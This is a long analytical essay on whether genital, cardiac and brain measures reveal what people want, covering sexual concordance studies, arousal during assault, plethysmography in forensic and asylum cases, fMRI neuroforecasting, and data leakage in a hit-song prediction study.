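In *The Relationship Between Sexual Functioning and Sexual Concordance in Women* (2019), Suschinsky, Huberman and colleagues measured vaginal and clitoral blood flow simultaneously in 64 women while the women rated their sexual arousal from 0 to 100. Earlier studies of patients had mostly found weaker concordance, or agreement between genital response and reported arousal, in women with sexual difficulties. The researchers expected the same, but women who reported trouble with desire or arousal had stronger concordance, specifically when changes in reported arousal were used to predict genital changes. Because the findings conflict, no general rule can convert a woman's genital reading into a level of felt arousal.

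The same study had to exclude five women who reported no change in sexual arousal during the film, because a correlation can't be calculated from ratings that don't vary. Excluding them was statistically reasonable, but it means that an average concordance score can omit the people whose words and bodies differ most.

### Response without consent

Laboratory volunteers have agreed to take part, and they usually face nothing worse than a film they dislike. In 2004 Roy Levin and Willy van Berlo reviewed evidence on people who had experienced forced or unwanted sexual contact. They concluded that such contact can cause genital responses and even orgasm in both sexes, and that neither response shows that the person consented. *Sexual Arousal Is Not a Reliable Sign of Sexual Desire* (2021), which quotes their conclusion, notes that they had to rely heavily on anecdotes and clinical reports.

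There is still little evidence on how often this happens. A later review, *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* (2024), screened 13,894 articles and reports and found only eight articles and one book with relevant data, covering 136 male and 250 female survivors. It confirmed that both men and women can respond physically, but the studies' methods differed too much to give an overall frequency. In a 2020 dissertation by Kayla Bunderson, 51 of 166 female survivors reported signs of sexual arousal during the assault. In a study of men at a counselling service, just under 20% said that their attacker had stimulated them until they ejaculated. People who answer surveys or seek counselling may differ from other survivors, and shame probably keeps many from reporting a response.

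The body could respond sexually without desire in several ways. Touch can trigger a reflex. Bullock and Beckson (2011), in *Male Victims of Sexual Assault*, describe ejaculation as essentially a spinal cord reflex that the brain can encourage or inhibit. Doctors use this reflex to collect sperm from men with spinal injuries by applying an electrical stimulus through the rectum. Fear can also contribute. In a 1983 experiment, men watching an erotic video had their strongest erections when threatened with an electric shock.

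A common theory is that vaginal lubrication evolved to protect women's genitals from injury, so it occurs in response to anything sexual, welcome or not. *Female sexual arousal response to implied sexual violence*, a University of Texas thesis, calls this the prevailing theory. In an experiment that fits it, Kelly Suschinsky and Martin Lalumière played men and women short recorded stories that differed in whether they involved sex, violence and consent. Men's genital responses were greatest for consensual, non-violent sex. Women's were similar for all the sexual stories, including one about an assault. The experiment is evidence that such responses occur, but it doesn't prove why they evolved, which is hard to test.

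Courts have nevertheless treated an erection as evidence of consent. Bullock and Beckson describe a British judge who dismissed a case because a man raped in prison admitted having had an erection. In another British case the judge told the jury to acquit for the same reason, and a Canadian court held that one could reasonably interpret an erection as consent. Some attackers try to make their victims ejaculate, which can confuse the victims and discourage them from going to the police. One man told researchers that he had always thought fear made an erection impossible, and that his own response had left him wondering whether something was wrong with him. In Bunderson's survey, the women who had responded physically told fewer people about the assault.

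### Heart and skin measures

Heart rate and skin conductance measure general arousal, so they are less specific than genital measures, and they may not show which emotion a person is feeling. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Erika Siegel and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies in which researchers induced emotions such as anger, fear or happiness in healthy adults while recording heart, skin and other bodily measures. Emotions changed many of these measures, but the pattern for one emotion did not clearly differ from the pattern for another. Readings also varied a lot within each emotion, so two frightened people, or one person frightened twice, might have quite different readings.

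However, Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review of 134 publications found considerable specificity when emotions were divided into subtypes. This may not contradict the other findings, because if fear of a spider and fear of an exam have different bodily patterns, averaging them under "fear" will hide both. But a decoder would then have to know what kind of situation the person was in before it could interpret the heartbeat, and the situation is often what one is trying to learn about.

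People may also misread the cause of their own arousal. In a 1970s experiment by Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron, a female interviewer approached men on either a frightening suspension bridge or an ordinary one and asked them to make up stories about pictures. The men on the frightening bridge put more sexual content into their stories and were much more likely to try to contact her afterwards. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

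### From response to desire

People who treat a bodily response as proof of desire rarely spell out their reasoning. Popular Science's *What Science Says About Arousal During Rape* quotes one blunt example from a blogger, who claims that a victim's orgasm shows that she wanted to be raped and makes the rape "an act of consensual sex". The general argument goes something like this:

1. The person's body responds to X.
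2. Bodies respond to things in this way because the person finds them relevant.
3. So the person wants X.

The first premise may be false even if the instrument works perfectly. The instrument can show that blood flow increased while X was present, but the cause may have been touch, fear or something the person was imagining. Genital responses also occur routinely during sleep in both sexes, without X present.

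The second premise sounds plausible because "relevant" can mean two things. It might mean only that the nervous system has registered X as sexual. That would explain why women respond to a story about an assault, but the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a person can recognise something as sexual and be repelled by it. "Relevant" might instead mean appealing. The conclusion would then be closer to following, but the premise would be false for many of the responses in the previous sections. The argument seems to work only if one accepts the premise in the first sense and draws the conclusion from the second.

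A respectable scientific theory gives the second premise more support than this. *Sexual Motivation (Desire)*, a review of how researchers evaluate treatments for low desire, sets out a model in which a sexual stimulus activates a "central motive state" in the brain. This state drives both genital blood flow and any movement towards the stimulus, and the size of the genital response depends directly on how active the state is. If this is right, a genital reading carries information about motivation. But even in this model, the genital response is an automatic reflex, while approaching the stimulus is voluntary. The model also has some trouble explaining the laboratory results for women, unless we say that women are motivated towards whatever their bodies respond to. Chivers and the psychologist Lori Brotto point out that this would mean women are sexually aroused by depictions of assault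 even when they report no such feeling, a conclusion they call "disturbing and false".

The evidence against inferring what a woman wants from her genital responses includes her behavior as well as her denials. Women's genital responses vary little between kinds of sexual material that they treat very differently in their lives, and a measure that hardly changes between things a person seeks out and things she avoids can't be a good guide to which is which. Relying on denials alone could be challenged as circular, since the issue is whether to believe the body or the person.

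Even when the attraction is real, it doesn't show that the person endorses it. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a married person may be strongly attracted to a colleague and sincerely want nothing to come of it.

### Why forensic clinics use the tests

The strongest reply is that people also deny desires they have. They may be ashamed, or have a lot to lose by admitting them. Chivers and colleagues cite a study in which women who felt more guilt about sex were more reluctant to report feeling sexually aroused, so some of the mismatch between body and report may come from the report. A man accused of abusing a child has far stronger reasons to lie. Clinicians commonly use penile plethysmography in assessing and treating male sex offenders, according to *Assessment of Female Sexual Arousal in Forensic Populations* (Knack, Murphy and colleagues, 2015).

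The usual forensic test compares a man's responses to material about children with his responses to material about adults. This is better than measuring only whether he responds at all, because differences in age, health or nervousness affect both responses. In *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Phallometric Test for Pedophilia in Nonadmitting Sex Offenders* (2001), Ray Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on offenders who denied any preference for children. The test was positive for 61% of the men with the most child victims and negative for 96% of comparison men, whose histories pointed to an interest in adult women.

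A positive result from such a test can be strong evidence, depending on who is tested. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 men, half of whom are attracted to children. The test would correctly identify 305 of those 500 and wrongly flag 20 of the others, so about 94% of the positive results would be right. If an employer used the same test to screen 1,000 job applicants, 20 of whom had the attraction, it would find 12 of them and wrongly flag 39 others, so about three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong. A negative result is weak evidence even in the clinic, since 195 of the 675 men who tested negative there would have the attraction. Some men can also suppress their responses.

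These calculations assume that the two percentages describe attraction, but the test was checked against the number and age of the men's victims and partners. Men with fewer child victims were less likely to test positive. The test may have missed an attraction in some of them, or they may have had other motives for the offence, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

Separate evidence suggests that the tests help predict reoffending. In a 1998 meta-analysis, the psychologists Karl Hanson and Monique Bussière found that sexual interest in children, as measured by plethysmography, correlated at 0.32 with later sexual offences. This was the strongest predictor they examined, though it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Hanson's 2005 follow-up with Kelly Morton-Bourgon also found that deviant sexual interests were an important predictor.

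The tests have some value for estimating risk and planning treatment in men who have already offended. They cannot show whether a man committed a particular crime, because people who feel an attraction may never act on it, and people can offend without it. The tests would probably work less well for women, because women's genital responses differ less between kinds of sexual material. Women commit about 5% of sex crimes in the United States and Canada, according to Knack and colleagues.

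The forensic cases show that arousal tests can sometimes reveal an attraction that a man denies. Clinicians who find one hope he will reject it, and they help him avoid acting on it. They don't treat it as what he really wants out of life. A man who already rejects the attraction, and sought treatment for that reason, could have the same test result as one who intends to offend again.

### Tests of asylum seekers

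People who face persecution for being gay can claim asylum in the European Union, and officials must decide whether to believe them. In the late 2000s, Czech authorities sent some male applicants for plethysmography. This use of the test is even weaker than the forensic one. A frightened man in an unfamiliar clinic might not respond to anything, and officials could take that as a sign that he had lied. He could also respond to both men and women, and officials would learn nothing from that about how he lived or why someone at home might want to harm him.

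The EU Court of Justice considered such evidence in *A, B and C* (joined cases C-148/13 to C-150/13), decided on 2 December 2014. Three men had applied for asylum in the Netherlands because they feared persecution as homosexuals, and the Dutch authorities had not believed them. One had offered to take a test to prove his homosexuality, and another had submitted a film of himself having sex with a man. The Dutch Council of State asked the Court what limits EU law placed on checking claims like theirs.

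The Court allowed officials to treat an applicant's statement about his orientation as a starting point and examine whether it was credible. But they could not question him in detail about his sexual practices, rely on stereotypes alone, or disbelieve him merely because he had not mentioned his orientation at the first opportunity. They also could not accept sexual acts, films of such acts or "tests" as evidence. The Court observed that such evidence did not necessarily prove anything, but it objected mainly that the evidence violated human dignity, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

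The ban applies even when the applicant volunteers. The Court reasoned that if officials accepted such evidence from one man, others would feel they had to offer it too, and it would become a requirement in practice.

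## Brain scans that forecast purchases and crowdfunding

Genital responses can occur in people who do not want whatever caused them. Brain activity in the seconds before a decision might be a better guide to what someone wants, because it is closer to the decision. Researchers have concentrated on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes more active when a person anticipates a reward. Measuring activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, improved the sales forecast in one of the advertising studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed.

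### Shopping in a scanner

In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) gave 26 young adults $20 to spend in each of two fMRI sessions. On each trial, participants saw a product, then its price, and then pressed "yes" or "no", with four seconds for each step. The two answers swapped sides at random so that nobody could prepare a finger movement. There were 80 products, each shown twice, at a quarter of the retail price. Participants chose to buy a 256-megabyte MP3 player for $16 in 37% of decisions, and a large S-shaped pillow for $7 in only 17%. After each session, one randomly chosen decision was binding, and the participant paid for the product if they had said yes.

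Showing the product before the price let the researchers separate the reactions to each. When the product appeared, the nucleus accumbens was more active if the person went on to buy it. When the price appeared, activity before a purchase was higher in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that seems to help weigh gains against losses, and lower in the right insula, which earlier studies had linked to the anticipation of pain. The researchers write in their abstract that excessive prices activated the insula, but they acknowledge later that its activity did not significantly track the gap between the price and what the person would pay. So insula activity helped to predict refusals, but high prices may not have caused that activity.

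A model using these three regions correctly classified 60% of trials as purchases or refusals. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the researchers had balanced the two kinds of trial. The 60% may be slightly too high, because they chose the right insula over the left after seeing that only the right one separated purchases from refusals in the same data. Reverse inference is a problem for anyone who calls the accumbens signal "wanting", but not for the score itself, which does not depend on what the activity means.

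After the scan, participants rated how much they wanted each product and how much they would pay for it. Models based on these ratings fitted the purchases far better than models based on the scans. On a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction), the models scored 0.528 with the ratings, 0.105 with the scans and 0.533 with both. Adding the scans improved the fit by a tiny but statistically reliable amount.

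The comparison slightly favours the ratings, because people gave them after making their choices. Someone who had just agreed twice to buy the MP3 player might have rated it higher to be consistent. People's earlier choices provide a simpler comparison. Those who bought a product at first bought it again 87% of the time, and those who refused it refused again 95% of the time. With equal numbers of initial purchases and refusals, predicting that people would repeat their first choice would be right about 91% of the time. Knutson and colleagues leave open whether scanning is worth its cost, and suggest that it might be most useful where people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences.

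### From one shopper to a market

Companies usually care more about how many people will buy something than about what one shopper wants. Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a small group to forecast the behaviour of a much larger one. The first example was partly an accident. For an experiment on peer influence, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore of Emory University had scanned the brains of about 30 teenagers as they listened to 15-second clips of 60 songs. Two years later, the researchers realised they could check how the songs had sold.

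The listeners' average activity in the nucleus accumbens was the best predictor of sales. It accounted for about 10% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.3), according to *Can Brain Scans Predict Music Sales?* (2011). The teenagers' own ratings did not correlate with sales. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* points out that the sales figures included albums and compilations, so a forgettable song could have "sold" well because of the other songs on the record. It also quotes the neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel, who thought that scans might supplement surveys and focus groups but said, "I would not invest in a company based on this."

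Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, designed their study as a forecast from the start and recorded choices as well as ratings. They scanned 30 people, with an average age of 23, while they considered 36 documentary projects from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each person saw a project's picture for two seconds and its description for six, then decided whether to contribute from a $5 allowance. One of these decisions was carried out with real money. The projects were still raising funds at the time, so nobody knew which would succeed. Weeks later, half of the projects had reached their funding targets.

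The scans predicted each person's own decisions poorly. A model using ratings that participants gave after the scan was right 86.4% of the time, while one using the brain regions was right 57.8% of the time. A model using both was right 85.7% of the time, so the scans added nothing useful.

For the Kickstarter results, brain activity was instead the better predictor. A model using the group's average ratings and choices was right 52.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a model using activity in the brain regions was right 59.1% of the time. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens contributed significantly. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did not help forecast which projects would succeed, although it had helped predict each participant's choices. A second study, with 32 people and another 36 projects, found the same pattern.

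### A shared reaction and a personal decision

The researchers explain this reversal with a theory that decisions happen in stages. First comes a quick emotional reaction, which involves the nucleus accumbens if something looks promising and the insula if it looks threatening. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this reaction with other considerations, such as memories, risks and how long the person would have to wait. Other circuits turn the result into action. On this theory, people share much of the first reaction but differ in what they add to it. In an article from his university, Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Genevsky compares the first reaction to people's response to the smell of fresh bread, which is similar for most people even if they don't all buy a loaf.

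Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put the idea in a simple formula:

U = V(shared) + V(personal)

Here U is an option's total value to one person. Suppose a film project has a shared value of +2, and its personal value is −3 for Ann, 0 for Ben and +3 for Carla. The totals are −1, 2 and 5, so Ann refuses and the other two contribute. Someone who knew only the shared value would wrongly predict that Ann contributes, but would get the average total right because the personal values average to zero.

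Now suppose the people in the scanner are all students short of money, with personal values of about −3. They would all refuse, and a forecaster relying on their choices would expect the project to fail even if the wider public liked it. A brain signal that tracked only the shared value would still predict the right outcome.

However, averaging should also remove personal differences from people's choices. The choices of a large, typical sample should therefore forecast well, and they are much cheaper to collect than scans. If the explanation is right, scans should have their greatest advantage when the sample is small or unlike the market.

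The 2025 study tested the second of these conditions. It used existing scans from groups of 37 and 40 people, of whom 32 and 33 had usable data. One group had judged 36 crowdfunding projects and the other had watched 32 YouTube videos. The researchers then recruited 2,956 online workers to choose between pairs of the same projects, and 992 to say whether they would keep watching each video after 15 seconds. They ranked the workers by similarity to the scanned group in age, sex, education and other characteristics, and compared the most similar quarter with the least similar quarter.

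The results for the crowdfunding projects fitted the theory. The scanned group's choices accounted for 19% of the variation in the preferences of the most similar workers, but only 8% for the least similar. Their brain activity accounted for 21% and 23%, respectively. Combining the two worked best for the most similar workers, accounting for 36%, so scans might still be useful when a company has a representative sample.

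The videos support the theory less well. Brain activity again accounted for about as much of the variation in one group of workers as in the other (19% and 23%), but the scanned group's choices accounted for less than 1% even among the most similar workers. An unrepresentative sample therefore can't be the main reason that choices forecast the videos' results poorly.

### How much of the reaction is shared

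Genevsky and colleagues also tested directly whether different people's brains responded similarly to the same items. In the nucleus accumbens, they report agreement scores of 0.44 for the crowdfunding projects and 0.41 for the videos. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the scores were 0.27 and 0.20. Only the accumbens scores were statistically significant, though that doesn't establish that the two regions differed.

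These scores are easy to misread. Judging by the test statistics reported with them, they describe how reliable the average of the whole group is, not how similar two people are. A standard formula converts one into the other. With 32 people and a score of 0.44, the correlation between two individuals is:

0.44 / (32 − 31 × 0.44) ≈ 0.02

The corresponding figure for the medial prefrontal cortex is about 0.01. So one person's accumbens response to a project gives almost no information about another person's. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since a single viewing in a scanner gives a very imprecise measurement. The data are compatible with a weak shared response that researchers can detect only by averaging dozens of scans, much as the facial-coding software needed dozens of viewers to detect a small difference in smiling. They do not support the university article's description of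 the responses as "remarkably consistent in lots of people".

### Stock prices

A share price is harder to forecast than whether a film project gets funded. If many investors are enthusiastic about a company, they will probably have bought its shares already and pushed up the price. Standard financial theory therefore implies that neither investors' choices nor the brain activity behind them should forecast later changes in the price.

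Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, tested this with 34 people in one experiment and 39 in another. Participants saw price graphs for 14 unnamed American stocks from 2015 and decided, for ten consecutive days, whether to bet a dollar that the price would rise the next day. Their choices did not forecast the prices in either experiment.

In the first experiment, the nucleus accumbens was more active before prices rose. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, publicly recording their plan beforehand, and did not find this result again (p = 0.96). In both experiments, the insula was more active when a price was about to reverse direction. Models trained on one experiment and tested on the other were right 58% to 66% of the time.

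Those models also used the previous day's price movement. In the first experiment, prices tended to reverse from one day to the next, and the two highest scores came from tests on that experiment's data. Some of the accuracy may therefore have come from price movements rather than brain activity. In the second experiment, the researchers selected stocks without this pattern, and the full model with brain activity was not significantly better than the simpler models.

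In the preprint *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance* (2023), van Brussel, Boksem and colleagues in Rotterdam scanned 34 professional investors with an average of 19 years in finance. The investors studied 44 anonymous company profiles from 2000–2011 and predicted whether each stock would beat its sector over the following year. They were right 52.6% of the time on average, close to chance. A model using their accumbens activity was right for 30 of the 44 stocks (68%, with a margin of error from 52% to 81%).

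This partly replicates the earlier stock study. Brain activity again forecast prices when choices did not. But the insula result did not recur, and the region that did forecast prices was the one that had failed to in Stallen's second experiment. The difference in timescale may explain this, since one study tested forecasts a day ahead and the other a year ahead.

The 68% accuracy also needs to be tested on stocks that weren't used to develop the model. The investors saw five screens of information about each company. Van Brussel and colleagues found that accumbens activity during the last two screens was unrelated to stock performance, then built their final model from activity during the first three. They chose these screens using the same 44 stocks on which they then measured accuracy. They call the findings exploratory and ask for studies that make forecasts before the outcomes are known.

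### How strong the forecasts are

The number of items matters as well as the number of people scanned, because each market forecast is about an item. A study of 36 projects has only 36 outcomes to test forecasts against, however many people view the projects.

| What the study forecast | People analysed | Items | Using choices or ratings | Using brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song sales | 27 or 32 (accounts differ) | 60 songs | No correlation | About 10% of variation |
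| Kickstarter success | 30 | 36 projects | 52.9% correct | 59.1% correct |
| Kickstarter success, second study | 32 | 36 projects | 55.8% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Next-day stock prices | 34 and 39 | 14 stocks per experiment | Not significant | 58–66% correct, with past prices |
| Stock performance after a year | 34 | 44 stocks | 43.2% correct | 68.2% correct |
| Online workers' preferences, projects | 32 | 36 projects | 10% of variation | 25% of variation |
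| Online workers' preferences, videos | 33 | 32 videos | Under 1% of variation | 22% of variation |

The first Kickstarter score, 59.1%, amounts to correct predictions for about 21 of 36 projects. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in five. The researchers report a p-value of 0.008, which is too small for 36 independent outcomes at that accuracy, so they must have counted repeated tests or viewings of the same projects as separate evidence.

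In the second study, only 14 of the 36 projects succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been right 61.1% of the time, the same as the brain model. Genevsky and colleagues instead compared the model with a chance level of 50%. They describe balancing the "yes" and "no" answers when predicting individual choices, but they do not mention doing the same with successes and failures when forecasting the projects.

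Their regressions, which treated each project as one case, are better evidence. They showed a significant link between accumbens activity and funding in both studies (p = 0.03 in the first). The researchers fixed the location of the accumbens in advance, using published coordinates. However, they chose which seconds of the scan to analyse by checking when activity differed between projects that later succeeded and those that failed, which makes a link easier to find.

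The type of picture on a project's page would also have given a much cheaper forecast than brain scans. In the first study, 10 of the 12 projects with a face in the picture succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 with a text title and 2 of the 12 with a place or object. Predicting success for the faces, failure for the places and objects, and a coin toss for the text titles would have been right about 72% of the time. This rule was devised after the results were known, and the researchers report that the accumbens result held when they controlled for the type of picture. But a company deciding whether to pay for scans should compare their forecasts with those based on simple facts about the product, as well as with a survey.

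The 2025 study is less independent than it may appear, since it reused scans from earlier work. Its online workers were also a poor substitute for a real market. Their preferences had correlations of only 0.12 with the original Kickstarter results and 0.24 with the real YouTube audience, neither of them significant. The researchers estimate that 20 to 25 people are enough for a forecast, but they did so by repeatedly resampling the people they had already scanned. A new group watching new videos would be a better test. (Knutson and Genevsky have both consulted for a division of the market-research company Ipsos.)

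Researchers also have some freedom to choose which brain region counts as a success. Activity in the accumbens forecast song sales and crowdfunding, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex forecast calls to a stop-smoking line, and activity in the insula forecast reversals in stock prices. The regions could reasonably differ because an exciting film, a health warning and a risky investment call for different kinds of thinking. But if a study tests three regions unrelated to the market, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will appear to forecast it. Preregistration guards against this, and the one preregistered experiment described here confirmed the effect in one region but not the other.

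*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* reports more mixed results than most of the literature, with only partial support for the idea that the ventral striatum tracks rewards of every kind. It suggests that different parts of the ventral striatum may be needed to forecast the popularity of, for example, comedies and horror films. That may be right, but it would give future studies even more regions to choose from.

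Publication bias is a further concern. By mid-2017 there were eight published fMRI studies of this kind, and each reported at least one brain measure that predicted the outcome. Five of the eight used fewer than 40 items. If the true correlation were about 0.3, as in the song study, a study with 36 items would fail to detect it about half the time. Some studies should therefore have failed even if neuroforecasting works. The absence of failures suggests that some went unpublished or that researchers tried several analyses before finding one that succeeded.

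Together, the studies make it plausible that accumbens activity contains some information about what will be popular. They do not establish how much, or whether it would justify the price of a scanner.

### What a forecast leaves out

If the theory of shared reactions is right, the signal that best forecasts what a crowd will do could be poor at predicting what any one member will do. The theory holds that personal considerations, such as a resolution to eat less sugar, enter at a later stage of the decision. In the Kickstarter study, participants' ratings were nearly useless for forecasting the market but predicted their own choices far better than their brain scans did.

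Activity in the nucleus accumbens does carry some information about the individual. It helped to predict individual purchases in the shopping task and individual contributions in the crowdfunding study. Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013), in *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value*, found that it was the best predictor of how much listeners valued music they were hearing for the first time. If the correlation between two people's responses is only about 0.02, most of what a scanner records from one person's accumbens is either personal to them or noise. Averaging across people removes both, which is useful for a forecast but not for learning about that person.

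The theory also implies that companies choosing products this way would favour whatever appeals to people before considerations such as cost, health or an earlier promise have had their full effect.

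## Hit-song prediction and EEG tests in marketing

Brain scanners are expensive and require people to lie still, so marketers would much rather use sensors that people can wear while sitting in a chair. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, reported that data from heart sensors on 33 listeners distinguished hit songs from flops with 97% accuracy. The fMRI forecasts of crowdfunding and share prices were right 58% to 68% of the time, so this would be a very large improvement from much cheaper equipment.

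### How a pulse became "immersion"

The listeners, whose average age was 24, sat in groups of five to eight and heard 24 recent songs while wearable sensors tracked their pulse. A streaming service chose the songs and decided which counted as hits, so the researchers couldn't pick songs that suited their method. Thirteen were hits, with more than 700,000 streams each, and the other 11 were flops.

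A commercial platform, Immersion Neuroscience, converted the heart data into an "immersion" score once a second. The score is supposed to combine attention with emotional response. Merritt and colleagues associate attention with dopamine acting on the front of the brain and emotional response with the release of oxytocin, and they infer both from nerve activity that affects the heart. Getting from the pulse to the listener's state of mind therefore requires several reverse inferences. The researchers measured neither chemical in this experiment, and their paper does not explain how the platform calculates the score.

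The neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch says in Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?* that immersion needs further validation and that some of the papers cited to support it had not been peer-reviewed. Paul Zak, the study's senior author, co-founded the company and is its "chief immersion officer", according to the same article.

For each song, the researchers averaged the scores of listeners who had not heard it before. They ended up using two numbers per song, the average immersion and a measure of its lowest moments, which they call retreat. This reduced an hour of heartbeat data from 33 people to a table with 24 rows, one per song.

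Average immersion was 4.17 for hits and 4.10 for flops (p = 0.028). A simple regression using both numbers classified 70% of the songs correctly, or about 17 of the 24. Calling every song a hit would have classified 13 correctly. The researchers had no other songs to test the regression on, so 17 may overstate its accuracy. (Their abstract gives 69%, which is the accuracy for hits alone and seems to come from artificial data.) Immersion had almost no correlation with the number of streams (0.03), although listeners' ratings did no better at separating unfamiliar hits from unfamiliar flops.

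### Ten thousand songs from 24

Machine learning usually needs far more than 24 examples, so Merritt and colleagues used a program to generate 10,000 artificial ones, each a row of numbers that followed the same statistical pattern as the real songs. They trained a combination of models on half of these rows and tested it on the other half, which produced the 97% figure. They also tested the model on the real songs.

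| Listening time | Simple regression | Machine learning, artificial songs | Machine learning, the 24 real songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole song | 70% | 97% | 96% |
| First minute | 66% | 74% | 66% |

Nearly all the weight in the combined model went to k-nearest neighbours, a method that gives a song the most common label among the three training examples with the most similar readings. The regression contributed nothing. Merritt and colleagues attribute this to complicated, non-linear effects of bodily signals that a regression misses. But k-nearest neighbours is also very good at memorising its training examples, which could produce the same result without any such effects.

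### Why the test was too easy

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into a model's training, so the test overstates how well the model would do on new cases. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls it "synthesis leakage" when artificial examples in the training and test sets come from the same original data.

Suppose Song A, a hit, has an immersion score of 4.20, and Song B, a flop, has a score of 4.15. A program makes 400 slightly altered copies of each, so Song A's copies have scores such as 4.199 and 4.201. It does the same for the other 22 songs, then shuffles all 9,600 copies and splits them evenly into training and test sets. Each set contains about 200 copies of every song. For a test copy with a score of 4.201, the nearest training examples are other copies of Song A, all labelled "hit". The model correctly predicts "hit", but only by matching the copy to Song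 A.

One could expose the problem by tossing a coin to decide which of the 24 songs to call hits before copying them. Immersion would then have no connection with success, but the model would still score close to 100%. With the same coin-toss labels, a model tested only on eight songs set aside before the copying would score about 50%, as it should.

Merritt and colleagues used a less crude program, which sampled from the overall pattern of the data instead of copying songs one by one. But it produced about 400 artificial songs for every real one, and all of them carried information from the same 24 real songs.

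Researchers at Princeton University identified this fault after the study received wide press coverage. When they corrected the split, using the data that Merritt and colleagues had released, the model did little better than random. With the artificial data, they could reach 100% accuracy. They also objected that the paper uses "neural" and "brain" 70 times but "heart" and "cardiac" only five times, which makes two or three numbers per song sound like much richer data.

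The critics published this on a project website and in a newsletter, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, rather than in a journal, and they don't give a figure for the corrected accuracy. But the researchers state in their paper that they generated the artificial data before dividing it, which is enough to establish the main point.

None of the paper's checks would have caught the error. Merritt and colleagues tested for overfitting by repeatedly dividing the data into ten parts, but those parts also contained artificial songs with a common origin. The model classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly, but this isn't independent evidence because the training data came from those songs. The researchers also report a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for hits. Even a model that correctly identified 13 out of 13 new hits would have a 95% interval reaching down to about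 75%. Generating more artificial songs cannot remove that uncertainty because it doesn't add any real songs.

The paper acknowledges that the model may have overfitted and that the researchers had no outside songs to test it on. Interviewed for PsyPost's *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs* (2023), Zak agreed that more songs and a different group of listeners were needed, but said he was confident the results would replicate. He had not answered Scientific American's questions about criticisms before its article came out, and the team does not appear to have published a reply about leakage.

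With only 24 songs, the Princeton result can't rule out a modest link between heart data and hits. But a modest link would be of little use to a record company, because hits are rare. Merritt and colleagues say that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits. If 40 of 1,000 new songs became hits, the simple regression, at its reported accuracies (69% for hits and 62% for flops), would pick out about 28 of them along with 365 flops, so only 7% of its picks would be hits.

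Medical researchers have made the same mistake. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of a popular method for generating artificial examples, more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth, but accuracy fell sharply when the data were split before the artificial cases were added. Of the 71 papers on such methods that the survey examined, 34 reported confining the artificial examples to the training data, and 36 did not specify whether they had. For leakage in general, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a count of 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

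### EEG and product choices

EEG measures brain activity more directly than a pulse sensor does, and it costs much less than fMRI. In *Using EEG to predict consumers' future choices*, Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015) recorded people's EEG as they looked at products one at a time, then asked them to choose between pairs of those products. At an electrode over the middle of the front of the head, the N200, a brief wave about a fifth of a second after something appears, was larger for preferred products, and theta activity, a slow rhythm, was weaker. The more the EEG differed between two products, the more accurately it predicted the choice, as one would expect if the signal tracked how strongly people preferred one product to the other.

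*Machines learn neuromarketing* (Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues, 2020) tested what EEG adds to asking people, which determines whether it is worth recording. Thirty-three people watched comedy sketches interrupted by commercials for six foods, with each commercial shown three times, while eight electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers lost two people's recordings. The participants then filled in a standard advertising questionnaire and chose between every pair of foods, six times per pair. They received the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted.

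The task was to distinguish each person's favourite food from their least favourite. The models' accuracy was about 64% with the questionnaire alone and 68.5% with EEG added.

The questionnaire did surprisingly badly, given that people had just said how much they liked each food and whether they intended to buy it. In the Kickstarter study, ratings predicted individual choices about 86% of the time, although people gave their ratings after choosing. Hakim and colleagues reduced the questionnaire to three summary scores that mixed opinions of the commercials with opinions of the foods. They report that these scores predicted better than the alternatives they tried, but asking people to rank the six foods would have been simpler and probably much harder for EEG to beat.

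They also tried to predict where each food stood in a person's ranking from 1 to 6. Here EEG seemed to help more, reducing the typical error (the root mean square) from 2.39 ranks to 1.91, or 20%. However, if each rank is equally common, a program that gives every food a rank of 3 has a typical error of:

√((4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9) / 6) ≈ 1.78

That is better than the model with EEG. Assigning ranks at random would give an error of about 2.42, almost the same as the questionnaire model's. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from predicting middle ranks more often. The choice between favourite and least favourite is a fairer test, and the gain was small there.

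### New people and new products

A company would want to use an EEG model on new people watching an unreleased commercial. Hakim and colleagues kept each person's three viewings of a commercial together when they divided the data, which prevents the most obvious leakage. But the training set still included the same people with other foods, and the same foods with other people, as the test set.

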